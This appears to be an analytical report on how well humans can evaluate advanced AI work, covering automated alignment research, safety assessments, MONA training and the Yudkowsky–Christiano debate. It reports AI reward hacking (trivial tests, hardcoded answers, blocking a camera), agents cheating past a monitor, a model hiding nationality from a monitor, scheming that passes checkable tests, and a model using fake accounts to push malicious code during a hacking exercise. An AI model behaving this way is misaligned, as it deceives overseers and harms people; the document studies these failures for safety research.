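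Researchers can test how an AI's behaviour carries over from work people can check to work they can't. Suppose people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels one and two, but not three. They can train an AI on level one and see how well it does at level two, which gives them some evidence about how it will do at level three. They can also look inside the AI for signs of its goals.

The behavioural test fails if the AI is scheming (covertly pursuing its own goal), because it could behave well on exactly the tasks that people can check. Some AIs might also learn to disguise what goes on inside them.

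### What experiments can settle

Carlsmith groups research by how people can evaluate it:

- In "number go up" research, they check whether a clear measurement improved, such as how well a model predicts text.
- In "normal science", they have to interpret results, but experiments or mathematics limit what they can reasonably conclude.
- In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue.

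This grouping doesn't depend on how hard the thinking was. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because people could test its predictions.

Much alignment research is normal science too. For example, Marks and colleagues (2025) examined whether different auditing methods could detect hidden objectives in language models. Other alignment research is conceptual, such as work on how a future AI might cause harm or what evidence would show that it is safe.

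Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment research. Researchers can observe and alter a model's inner workings far more easily than neuroscientists can study a brain, and they can run experiments at computer speed. Companies also need reliable ways to evaluate AI work in biology, business and AI development, so they have a reason to pay for better ones.

His main hope is that AIs could then do a huge amount of experimental research on how to evaluate conceptual work. They could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI help lets those people catch them. They could test whether physicists from other fields can reproduce recent results in string theory with help from an AI that has never seen those results. They could also test forecasts on events that happened after an AI's training data ended.

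Carlsmith himself points out some limits to this optimism. Developers can try again after a failed training run, but they might not get a second chance after a mistake in a safety argument. Companies might also automate AI development long before they automate biology, in which case better evaluation methods would arrive too late.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a further reason for doubt. Developers can measure whether a model has become more capable by giving it harder tasks. They can't directly measure whether it would behave well if it had the chance to cause a catastrophe, because they can't safely give it that chance. They have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and rely on fallible judgment about how much those reveal.

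Carlsmith accepts that any argument for an AI's safety is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this for a first alignment MVP without major new theory. Bowkis and colleagues think that combining the evidence could go badly wrong.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues describe a chain of AI agents. Agent 0 and its human colleagues study Agent 1 and produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2, and so on. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming, the assessment could be convincing and badly wrong.

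They worry most about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Some tasks without clear criteria are still easy to judge. For example, people reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, though few could say exactly how. It is much harder to judge how well a test of honesty predicts what an AI will do in a real emergency.

Human researchers also make mistakes on these tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why an AI's mistakes may be harder to catch.

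Training AI on human approval of its research removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.

AIs also make mistakes that people wouldn't expect. An AI that wrote a test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not check for it.

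Some safety arguments may be impossible for people to follow because they use unfamiliar concepts or patterns that an AI found in vast amounts of data.

Finally, copies of one AI share the same training, so their mistakes are likely to be more alike than those of different human researchers. The volume of research done by AIs could make all of this worse by pressuring reviewers to hurry.

The argument about training has the best experimental support, because Wen and colleagues showed that training can make wrong answers more persuasive to people. The other reasons are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers catch AI and human errors in alignment research. Human scientists can also share a mistake, as when most physicists in the 19th century believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether.

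Scientists often correct their mistakes eventually, as physicists did when they gave up the ether after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, since they might discover their mistake only after deploying a dangerous AI. They are right about any failure serious enough to end the chance of correcting it, but too pessimistic about small failures, which companies can survive and learn from.

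### Ten papers that share an assumption

Correct papers can also lead to a wrong safety assessment. Suppose ten papers each report evidence that a new AI is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AIs behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten could be worthless.

The numbers in this example are made up to show the size of the effect. An overseer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI is scheming. Each experiment gives a reassuring result 90% of the time if the AI is not scheming, and 30% of the time if it is. There is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming AI also gets a reassuring result 90% of the time.

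| Papers, all reassuring | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |
| 100 | practically zero | 2.4% |

The column for independent papers ignores the chance that the theory is wrong. After ten papers, an overseer who makes this mistake puts the chance of scheming at about 1 in 236,000, when it is really about 1 in 41. Another 90 papers based on the same theory would hardly change the true figure, because they would look just as reassuring if the theory were wrong. One paper based on a different theory, with its own 10% chance of being wrong, would lower the true figure to about 1 in 100.

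This overseer at least knows about the shared theory. Real papers may share assumptions that nobody has noticed. Engineers who assess the safety of other systems sometimes map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, but they can only include the dependencies they know about.

An overseer who asks an AI to pick out the few papers that matter most would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest instead having an AI produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found, so that the overseer has far less to read. A separate AI would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, which would show how much those studies had left out.

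Methods such as debate don't yet solve this problem. Bowkis and colleagues think none of them can satisfactorily recombine the parts of a claim when those parts are uncertain and related to each other.

### Automated researchers with a score to improve

AI systems can already do useful alignment research when they have a good measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten alignment failures to reduce. These included deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

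The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five. Each team tried to train one failure out of a small open model. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour, received its scores and tried again. Agents on the same team could read about each other's results, and each agent could continue for up to 48 hours.

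On each benchmark, the researchers scored a method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. A method that raised a model from 60% to 80% closed half of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks, so it was zero if any benchmark showed no improvement. The researchers also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and had another AI hold open-ended conversations with the model to try to provoke the bad behaviour.

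For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all of the open-ended tests. The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In some comparisons on sycophancy, the full set-up closed 23% to 29% of the gap.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop them. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The automated search took 6.4 hours on average to do this. However, the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the scores. Each automated result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of its lead was luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

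A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), and none of the 39 became a reported result. Most of the cheating consisted of rerunning the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

The check for side effects was also fairly loose and could miss a drop of about 11 percentage points in a model's other abilities. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, and in five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points.

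In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than itself. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise this score, so the result is weaker evidence of real improvement than a result on a test Sonnet 5 had never seen would be.

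### Why benchmarks are the easier part

A benchmark lets people make the hard judgment in advance, by deciding what counts as deception and which questions reveal it. A computer can then score hundreds of attempts. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. Without that work, the agents would have had no reliable score to improve.

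The most dangerous failures may not have a benchmark. Researchers can't write one for a failure they haven't thought of. Some failures may also appear only after an AI has worked alone for days, and Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on these because each test would take much longer than half an hour.

Benchmarks also become less informative when developers train against them. Ajeya Cotra, who proposed the sandwiching design for testing AI help, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether companies' training only taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Chen and colleagues found some support for this. When their agents worked to raise scores on only one benchmark, the results did not carry over to other tests.

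### Outside experts judge a safety claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a full safety assessment published in August 2026, builds its case on misalignment from a chain of claims. It argues that the company's models probably don't have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe misalignment pervading a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

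Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed part of Anthropic's risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not the company's safeguards or alignment training.

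They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the unpublished version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion but little of its argument. Their own reason is easier to test, because people can give a model dangerous tasks in a safe setting and see whether it fails, provided it isn't hiding what it can do. But this reason gets weaker as models become more capable.

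Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access for a separate assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. The redactions covered most of what METR had found most informative, so outside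 readers can't check how METR reached its view.

Experts can disagree even when they have seen an AI misbehave. The AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or the models' awareness that they were being tested. If awareness was the reason, the improvement might not last outside the test.

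### A safety assessment under the four standards

Suppose a company has written a safety assessment of a new AI system and someone has to decide whether to accept it.

Under the individual standard, a careful reader can find an untested claim or a danger that the company overlooked. She can't repeat the experiments or see the redacted evidence, and even with full access she couldn't read all of the evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of AI test sessions for signs that Claude had broken into real systems. At five minutes a record, one person would need almost six working years to read them.

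Specialists can evaluate more of this research. METR's reviewers worked out which parts of Anthropic's argument supported its conclusion and which did not. A panel can also judge whether a test was fair or whether a statistical claim follows from the data. It is much less reliable at estimating the chance that an AI has an undetected harmful goal. Its members have no track record on such questions, and Cotra notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Adding reviewers would help little if they all shared the field's assumptions, because shared errors don't average out.

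The institutional standard works well for common failures that do limited damage. Widespread use will reveal how often an AI flatters people or writes faulty code. If a million sessions pass without serious harm, the rate of serious harm in sessions like those is probably below about 3 in a million. But we learn little from this about how the AI will behave the first time it can do something irreversible. Institutions also need time. METR's misalignment review, published in October, covered models as they stood in July.

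AI help makes much larger searches possible, but it can leave gaps. Anthropic used AI agents to search its 141,000 records and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across a set of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At one minute a record, a person would have needed about 4,000 working years to read all 481 million.

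People can check any incident Claude reports, but to believe there are no others, they have to trust a search by the model family they are investigating. The same problem affects Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which Anthropic included in the *Risk Report*.

Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could show how far to trust this kind of help. One team would have an AI hide errors in research papers, and another team would search for them with AI assistance. The share of errors the second team missed would give overseers a measured error rate, which current safety assessments lack. The true rate could be higher, because the errors that matter most may be ones nobody knows how to plant.

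## Is work that humans can evaluate enough for what people want from advanced AI?

People want advanced AI to find cures, write software and give good advice without harming them through plans they never understood. Limiting AI to work that humans can evaluate gives up some of these benefits to avoid some of the harm. The Google DeepMind researchers who developed MONA think this trade-off is probably worthwhile for very capable AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people will never be able to check the work that matters most. They disagree partly because they have different kinds of evaluation in mind.

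### How MONA trains an AI

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", turns Christiano's idea of an approval-directed agent into a training method. It changes one part of reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn rewards. Ordinarily the AI learns to choose each action for the total reward that follows:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for later steps, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's approval:

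r₁ + A₁

A₁ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. She makes it without seeing what the step leads to. The AI can still carry out a long plan, but training encourages only plans in which each step looks useful to her at the time.

The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues are mainly concerned with hacks that take several steps, because an early step can look harmless while it sets up a later one.

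In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of those tests it passed, and this score counted ten times as much as the score for the tests.

Suppose the model can write either demanding tests, of which its program will pass 60%, or trivial tests, which its program will pass completely. Both sets would earn the full 0.1 for test writing. Ordinary training adds the program's score to this, so the trivial tests lead to a total of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 and the demanding ones to 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, and the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the model gets 0.1 for writing either set, so it gains nothing by making the next step easier.

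The real models behaved similarly. In ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced programs that scored well on the model's own tests but badly on tests the researchers had held back. Training with MONA produced programs that scored lower on the model's own tests but higher on the held-back ones.

The second experiment used invented loan applicants whose cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and whose nationality predicted it every time. The model had to summarise each application without revealing nationality, while a monitor checked the summary, and then decide from the summary alone. With ordinary training it made nearly perfect decisions, which it could only do by conveying nationality in ways the monitor missed. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but raised doubts about the same finances when the researchers changed her nationality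 to English. Farquhar and colleagues report that with MONA the model was right about 70% of the time, the best it could do without conveying nationality.

The third experiment used the small grid world in which an agent can block a camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the original researchers' released data. After ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of attempts and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of attempts.

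In all three experiments, software took the place of the human overseer. In the grid world, the approval was calculated from a policy that already behaved correctly. The results are good evidence that MONA removes an incentive to set up later cheating, but they don't show that people can give approval as good as MONA needs. MONA also doesn't stop a model from fooling the overseer in a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test.

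### The case that the ceiling is high enough

Farquhar and colleagues write that, for AI far more capable than people, giving up excellent plans that people can't understand is "likely a worthwhile trade". They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when developers could usually notice and fix cheating.

The MONA paper gives some grounds for thinking that an AI trained with MONA would still be very useful. It could work at a speed and scale that no person can match, and could invent new strategies and explain why they should work. The paper also proves that if the overseer's approval correctly predicts how well she would do by finishing the task herself, an AI that learns MONA's rule perfectly will do at least as well as she would.

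Suppose someone would have a 50% chance of finishing a project if she chose the next step herself. The AI suggests a step she had not thought of, and she correctly sees that it would raise her chance to 60%. Its next suggestion raises it to 68%. The AI outperforms her by finding steps that she can recognise as good but would not have found. If she misjudges the steps, this improvement is no longer guaranteed.

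How much useful work this allows depends on who approves it. One reader with a few minutes would approve too little good work and too much that only looks good. Experts can judge more, but reviewers in Si and colleagues' study could not predict which research ideas would succeed. An AI trained on such forecasts might do a lot of mediocre research. In the grid world, when the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent also had to learn from a few steps of real results to do the task well. Even with large errors, some number of steps gave good performance without cheating, but with too many the agent cheated again.

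The assisted standard suits MONA better. An overseer may pay for thousands of hours of research, run a prediction market or listen to AI systems debate before approving a step. The institutional standard depends on results, so it can't provide MONA's training signal, though people can still test what the AI has made before using it.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In item 30 of *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky claims that work humans can check could not be enough for a pivotal act. He uses that term for something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

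He reasons that if people can't already perform such an act, an AI that can must know something they don't, at least that a certain series of actions will bring about the result they want. People then can't work out all the effects of those actions from their own knowledge, unless the AI is much weaker than they are in that field. He concludes that "there is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable", where AGI means an AI with general abilities like a person's.

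The argument is strong under the individual and expert standards. If nobody on a panel has the knowledge that a plan depends on, adding members who also lack it won't help. Yudkowsky points out that people couldn't be sure of catching even a human as clever as themselves who was trying to fool them.

This argument is weaker under the assisted standard. The Riemann proof depended on mathematics that nobody knew, yet people using checking software established within a day that it was correct. So an AI can know things that people don't and still produce work they can check. But a plan has to work in the world, and a proof assistant can't check that. Yudkowsky argues in his previous item that people can't tell from an AI's output what its consequences will be.

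Another AI might help people find the flaws in a plan. But Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced AIs to work together against the people who use them to check each other. In one of his examples, an AI asked to check a design for tiny machines approves a dangerous design because the AI that produced it has promised the checker half the universe.

Whether the objection still holds under the institutional standard depends on how people can test the plan. Yudkowsky compares a superintelligence's plans to an air conditioner shown to someone in the 13th century, who couldn't tell from the design why cold air would come out. That person could still build one, switch it on and feel the cold. They might use it for years without learning of a slower harm, as people did with the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Chemists introduced these around 1930, and the first serious warning came in 1974,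 which still left governments time to phase them out. A plan meant to change the world's future in a single act may not allow a trial run or a second attempt.

Yudkowsky also sets a very high standard for checking a plan when he asks people to foresee all of its results. No engineer can foresee every result of building a new bridge, and people still have good reason to drive over it. The standard makes more sense in the situation he has in mind, where a single unforeseen result could kill everyone.

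### Christiano's reply

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls this claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He says it doesn't fit practical experience in research and development, where verifying work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. He gives no further argument, and warns that he states most of his disagreements without argument.

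His experience is largely of work judged by the institutional standard. Engineers learn whether an engine works by running prototypes, and chemists learn whether a reaction works by trying it, so both can judge work they couldn't have produced. This is good evidence that people can check an AI's inventions by testing them, but much weaker evidence that they can check a plan by reading it, which Yudkowsky denies.

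Christiano also rejects the idea that safety requires a pivotal act. He thinks AI systems that do what people intend could reduce the danger gradually, for example by contributing to alignment research or by convincingly demonstrating the risk from systems that don't. He expects the first AI systems with a huge effect on the world to learn on smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects that involve many people. If he is right, people can evaluate the work in pieces, and no single piece has to make the world safe on its own.

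He is less worried than Yudkowsky about AIs conspiring. He argues that developers don't have to rely on an AI's reasons for being honest, because they can use training to search for an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. He also thinks AI may surpass people at research no later than it surpasses them at persuasion, since developers will train it mainly for research. These hopes are reasonable, but they depend on people being able to tell a compelling objection from a misleading one, and experiments on AI debate give mixed results on this.

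Christiano himself lists the difficulty that many bad actions have no consequences people can recognise for years, and by then the world may be too complicated for people to judge whether the actions were bad. His reply to Yudkowsky is therefore convincing for a new battery but much less so for a plan to reorganise an economy.

### What people lose without AlphaGo's kind of move

When AlphaGo played Move 37, it estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have chosen that move. An overseer who approved moves by human judgment would almost certainly have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues admit that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, for an AI trained with MONA.

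This argument is about foresight, so it applies to the individual and expert standards but not to people who can wait for the result. Nobody needs MONA for Go, because the final result is a reliable test. The serious losses are in fields such as diplomacy or business strategy, where there may be brilliant plans that people can't understand, but results are hard to measure. If a plan people can't understand seems to succeed in one of these fields, it may be brilliant, or it may have exploited a fault in how people measure success.

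A plan that people can't follow might bring a benefit G if it is good or do harm L if it is bad. Accepting it is worthwhile on average only if its chance of being good is greater than L/(L + G). That threshold is 50% when the harm would be as large as the benefit, 90% when it would be 9 times as large, and 99.9% when it would be 999 times as large. People might accept a baffling chess opening or advertising campaign on these terms, but they would rarely have grounds for 99.9% confidence in a plan they couldn't follow.

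People can also learn to follow more plans. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach four chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays far better than any person. The researchers looked inside the program for patterns that influenced its plans. They kept those that contained something missing from human games and that another AI could learn, then picked positions to illustrate each one.

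The grandmasters first chose their own moves in these positions. They then saw the moves AlphaZero preferred and how it expected the game to continue, and afterward tried new positions based on the same ideas. The four grandmasters' scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Together they found about 13 of 52 moves before the lesson and 24 of 52 after.

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero would have first moved it to a different square, to provoke a pawn into advancing, and then retreated to the natural one. The advanced pawn left the enemy king exposed, so giving up the queen several moves later could be worthwhile. After seeing this, the grandmaster called the move "clever". The grandmaster found none of the four moves based on that idea before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

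The experiment was small. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle, and the later positions may have been easier than the earlier ones. The researchers had also selected ideas that seemed teachable, so the results don't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Even after the lesson, some of the world's best players missed more than half of the moves.

Still, it shows that the expert standard isn't fixed, since a panel could learn with AI help to approve good plans it would once have rejected. Schut and colleagues counted a move as correct if AlphaZero would have played it, which is sensible in chess because AlphaZero wins. But if an AI taught diplomats its ideas and they came to agree with it more often, the same kind of score would rise whether the ideas were good or the AI had misled them.

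### Developers who accept no limit

Even a limit that allows plenty of good work may not last if other developers ignore it. In the MIRI list, Yudkowsky made a related point about developers who look inside an AI that is still too weak to be dangerous and find that it is planning to kill people. If DeepMind refused to run that system, he wrote, Facebook's AI lab might destroy the world two years later.

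How much a developer loses to less careful rivals depends on the standard it uses. A company that requires Lean certificates for its mathematics loses very little, because the Riemann proof took only minutes to check once the files were ready, but a company that relies on one employee to approve everything unaided will fall far behind. A three-year trial also causes a long delay, but drug companies accept this because none of them may sell a new medicine without one. A law that binds every competitor can therefore keep a slow standard in use. Such a standard is harder to enforce on AI that a company uses internally or in a country with different laws.

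Sebastian Farquhar hopes that a coalition would support AI designed to be good enough, as long as people could still have "the nice things they want". He calls this "a hope and a gamble". The competition argument gives a reason to doubt that developers would respect the ceiling unless they were made to, but it doesn't prove that work within the ceiling is too little for people's needs.

### Five benefits under four standards

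The table applies the evidence on each standard to five things people might want from advanced AI.

| Benefit | Individual standard | Expert standard | Institutional standard | Assisted standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very long proof | No | Too long to check reliably | Yes, if mathematicians can simplify it over time | Yes, if people confirm the formal statement |
| A new drug | No | Can judge the dose and the trial's design, but not whether the drug works | Yes for common effects, slowly for rare harms | Can analyse the evidence, but patients must still take part in a trial |
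| A large program | Can tell whether visible features work | Can find many faults, but not show that none remain | Use reveals common faults, but perhaps not a hidden backdoor | Can confirm faults an AI finds, and prove properties someone has defined |
| A thirty-year policy | No | Can catch factual errors and known side effects | Too late, and nobody can rerun the thirty years | Can expose weak arguments, but not confirm the forecast |
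| A safety assessment | Can notice an untested claim | Can judge the tests, but not the chance of a hidden goal | Can measure common failures, but not safely wait for a catastrophe | Can search far more records, but has to trust the search |

For someone with cancer, work that humans can evaluate is enough if evaluation includes clinical trials, but it falls far short if evaluation means only a doctor's unaided opinion of a molecule. Many other benefits can also be tested without first understanding the invention. People can measure whether a crop yields more, a battery lasts longer or a factory uses less energy. They can get these benefits from a very capable AI as long as a failed test does little damage.

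One standard is almost enough to judge the proof, and another the drug, but the program needs several. Users can report what goes wrong, AI can look for security flaws, and software can prove the few properties that matter most. People would still have to accept some risk of an undiscovered fault, as they do with programs that humans write.

None of the standards works well for the thirty-year policy. A government can evaluate it better by dividing it into stages. If an AI designs a pension reform, officials can try it in one region, compare the early effects with the forecast and keep the power to reverse it. They will learn whether people save more in the first five years, but not whether the scheme can pay its pensioners in the thirtieth. The ceiling would therefore rule out an irreversible version, however good it was.

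Removing the ceiling would not fully solve this problem. An unrestricted AI might design a better pension scheme, but the government would have only the AI's claim that it was better. People who find the ceiling too low for such policies are therefore asking the government to trust the AI instead of checking its work. To do that sensibly, ministers would need good evidence that the AI was competent and honest. That evidence would come from a safety assessment, which is also hard to judge.

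### What happens when results become rewards

An overseer who moves from her own opinion to expert forecasts, and then to the results of trials, can accept more kinds of work, but she may also give the AI more ways to win approval it doesn't deserve. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which forecasts alone cause this problem. Suppose the overseer of the loan model lets a prediction market decide how much approval the model gets. Traders notice that the summaries contain hidden clues about nationality, correctly predict that the loans will do well and bid up the price. The overseer then rewards the model for including the clues, without knowing they exist.

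The researchers tested a version of MONA that did use results. They gave each loan summary to a fixed copy of the model, which made the decision, and used the outcome as approval for the summary. The cheating came back, as the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary and the fixed copy picked up the hints. The model in training had no later step of its own to plan for, but it still got more reward by influencing the fixed copy's decision.

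Verdicts from real institutions would cause the same problem if developers used them as rewards. An AI might propose drugs and also help design their trials, with its developers waiting three years and then rewarding every step that led to a successful trial. The AI would get more reward by finding drugs that work, but also by choosing a flattering measure of success, leaving out frail patients or defining side effects narrowly. A reviewer might find each choice defensible. MONA protects people because it settles each step's reward before the step's consequences arrive. Here the consequences determine the reward, so the developers have gone back to ordinary reinforcement learning with a very long delay.

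Developers don't have to reward the AI for the trial's verdict. They could reward it only for how good its proposals look to reviewers in advance, and use the trial only to decide whether patients get the drug. The trial would then still protect patients, and training would give the AI no incentive to rig it. But the developers would have to be careful about how they chose which AI to keep. If they trained twenty versions and always continued with the one whose drugs passed the most trials, they would be selecting for good trial results even though they never used those results as a reward.

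Reviewers could also learn from old trials to judge new proposals better. This seems safer than rewarding the AI for its own results, because the reward for a proposal still can't depend on how that proposal turns out. But if some old trials were misleading, reviewers would learn to approve the kinds of proposal that mislead.

Heath tried something similar in the grid world, replacing the perfect approval with a predictor trained on examples of correct and cheating behaviour. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of attempts, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It may just have been too incompetent to cheat, since it had at most a few thousand steps of training, while the original agents had about a million. The predictor also learned from correctly labelled examples, whereas a drug regulator can't be sure that its past verdicts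 were all correct.

Developers could train an AI on the short-term results of its actions and exclude the long-term ones. In the discussion of the method, Rohin Shah, one of MONA's developers, suggested letting the overseer of an AI that uses a computer see the immediate effect of each action. If the AI is booking a restaurant and opens the menu by mistake, the overseer can then approve of going back. This would prevent many silly errors and give the AI little room to scheme. A developer could also count real rewards for the next few steps and use approval for everything beyond them. In the grid world, counting more steps tended to improve performance but made cheating more likely. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step too small to do unacceptable damage, which may severely restrict a very capable AI.

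Some results are much safer to use as rewards than others. An AI can't influence the laboratory measurements in the protein competition CASP, and a Go program can't change the rules that decide who wins. Developers could therefore train on these results even if nobody understands the AI's strategies. They should be much more reluctant to train on the results of a trial that the AI helped to design, or on sales figures it can raise by misleading customers. The outcome of a thirty-year policy would be even less safe to use, because the people judging it might have been taking the AI's advice for most of their working lives.
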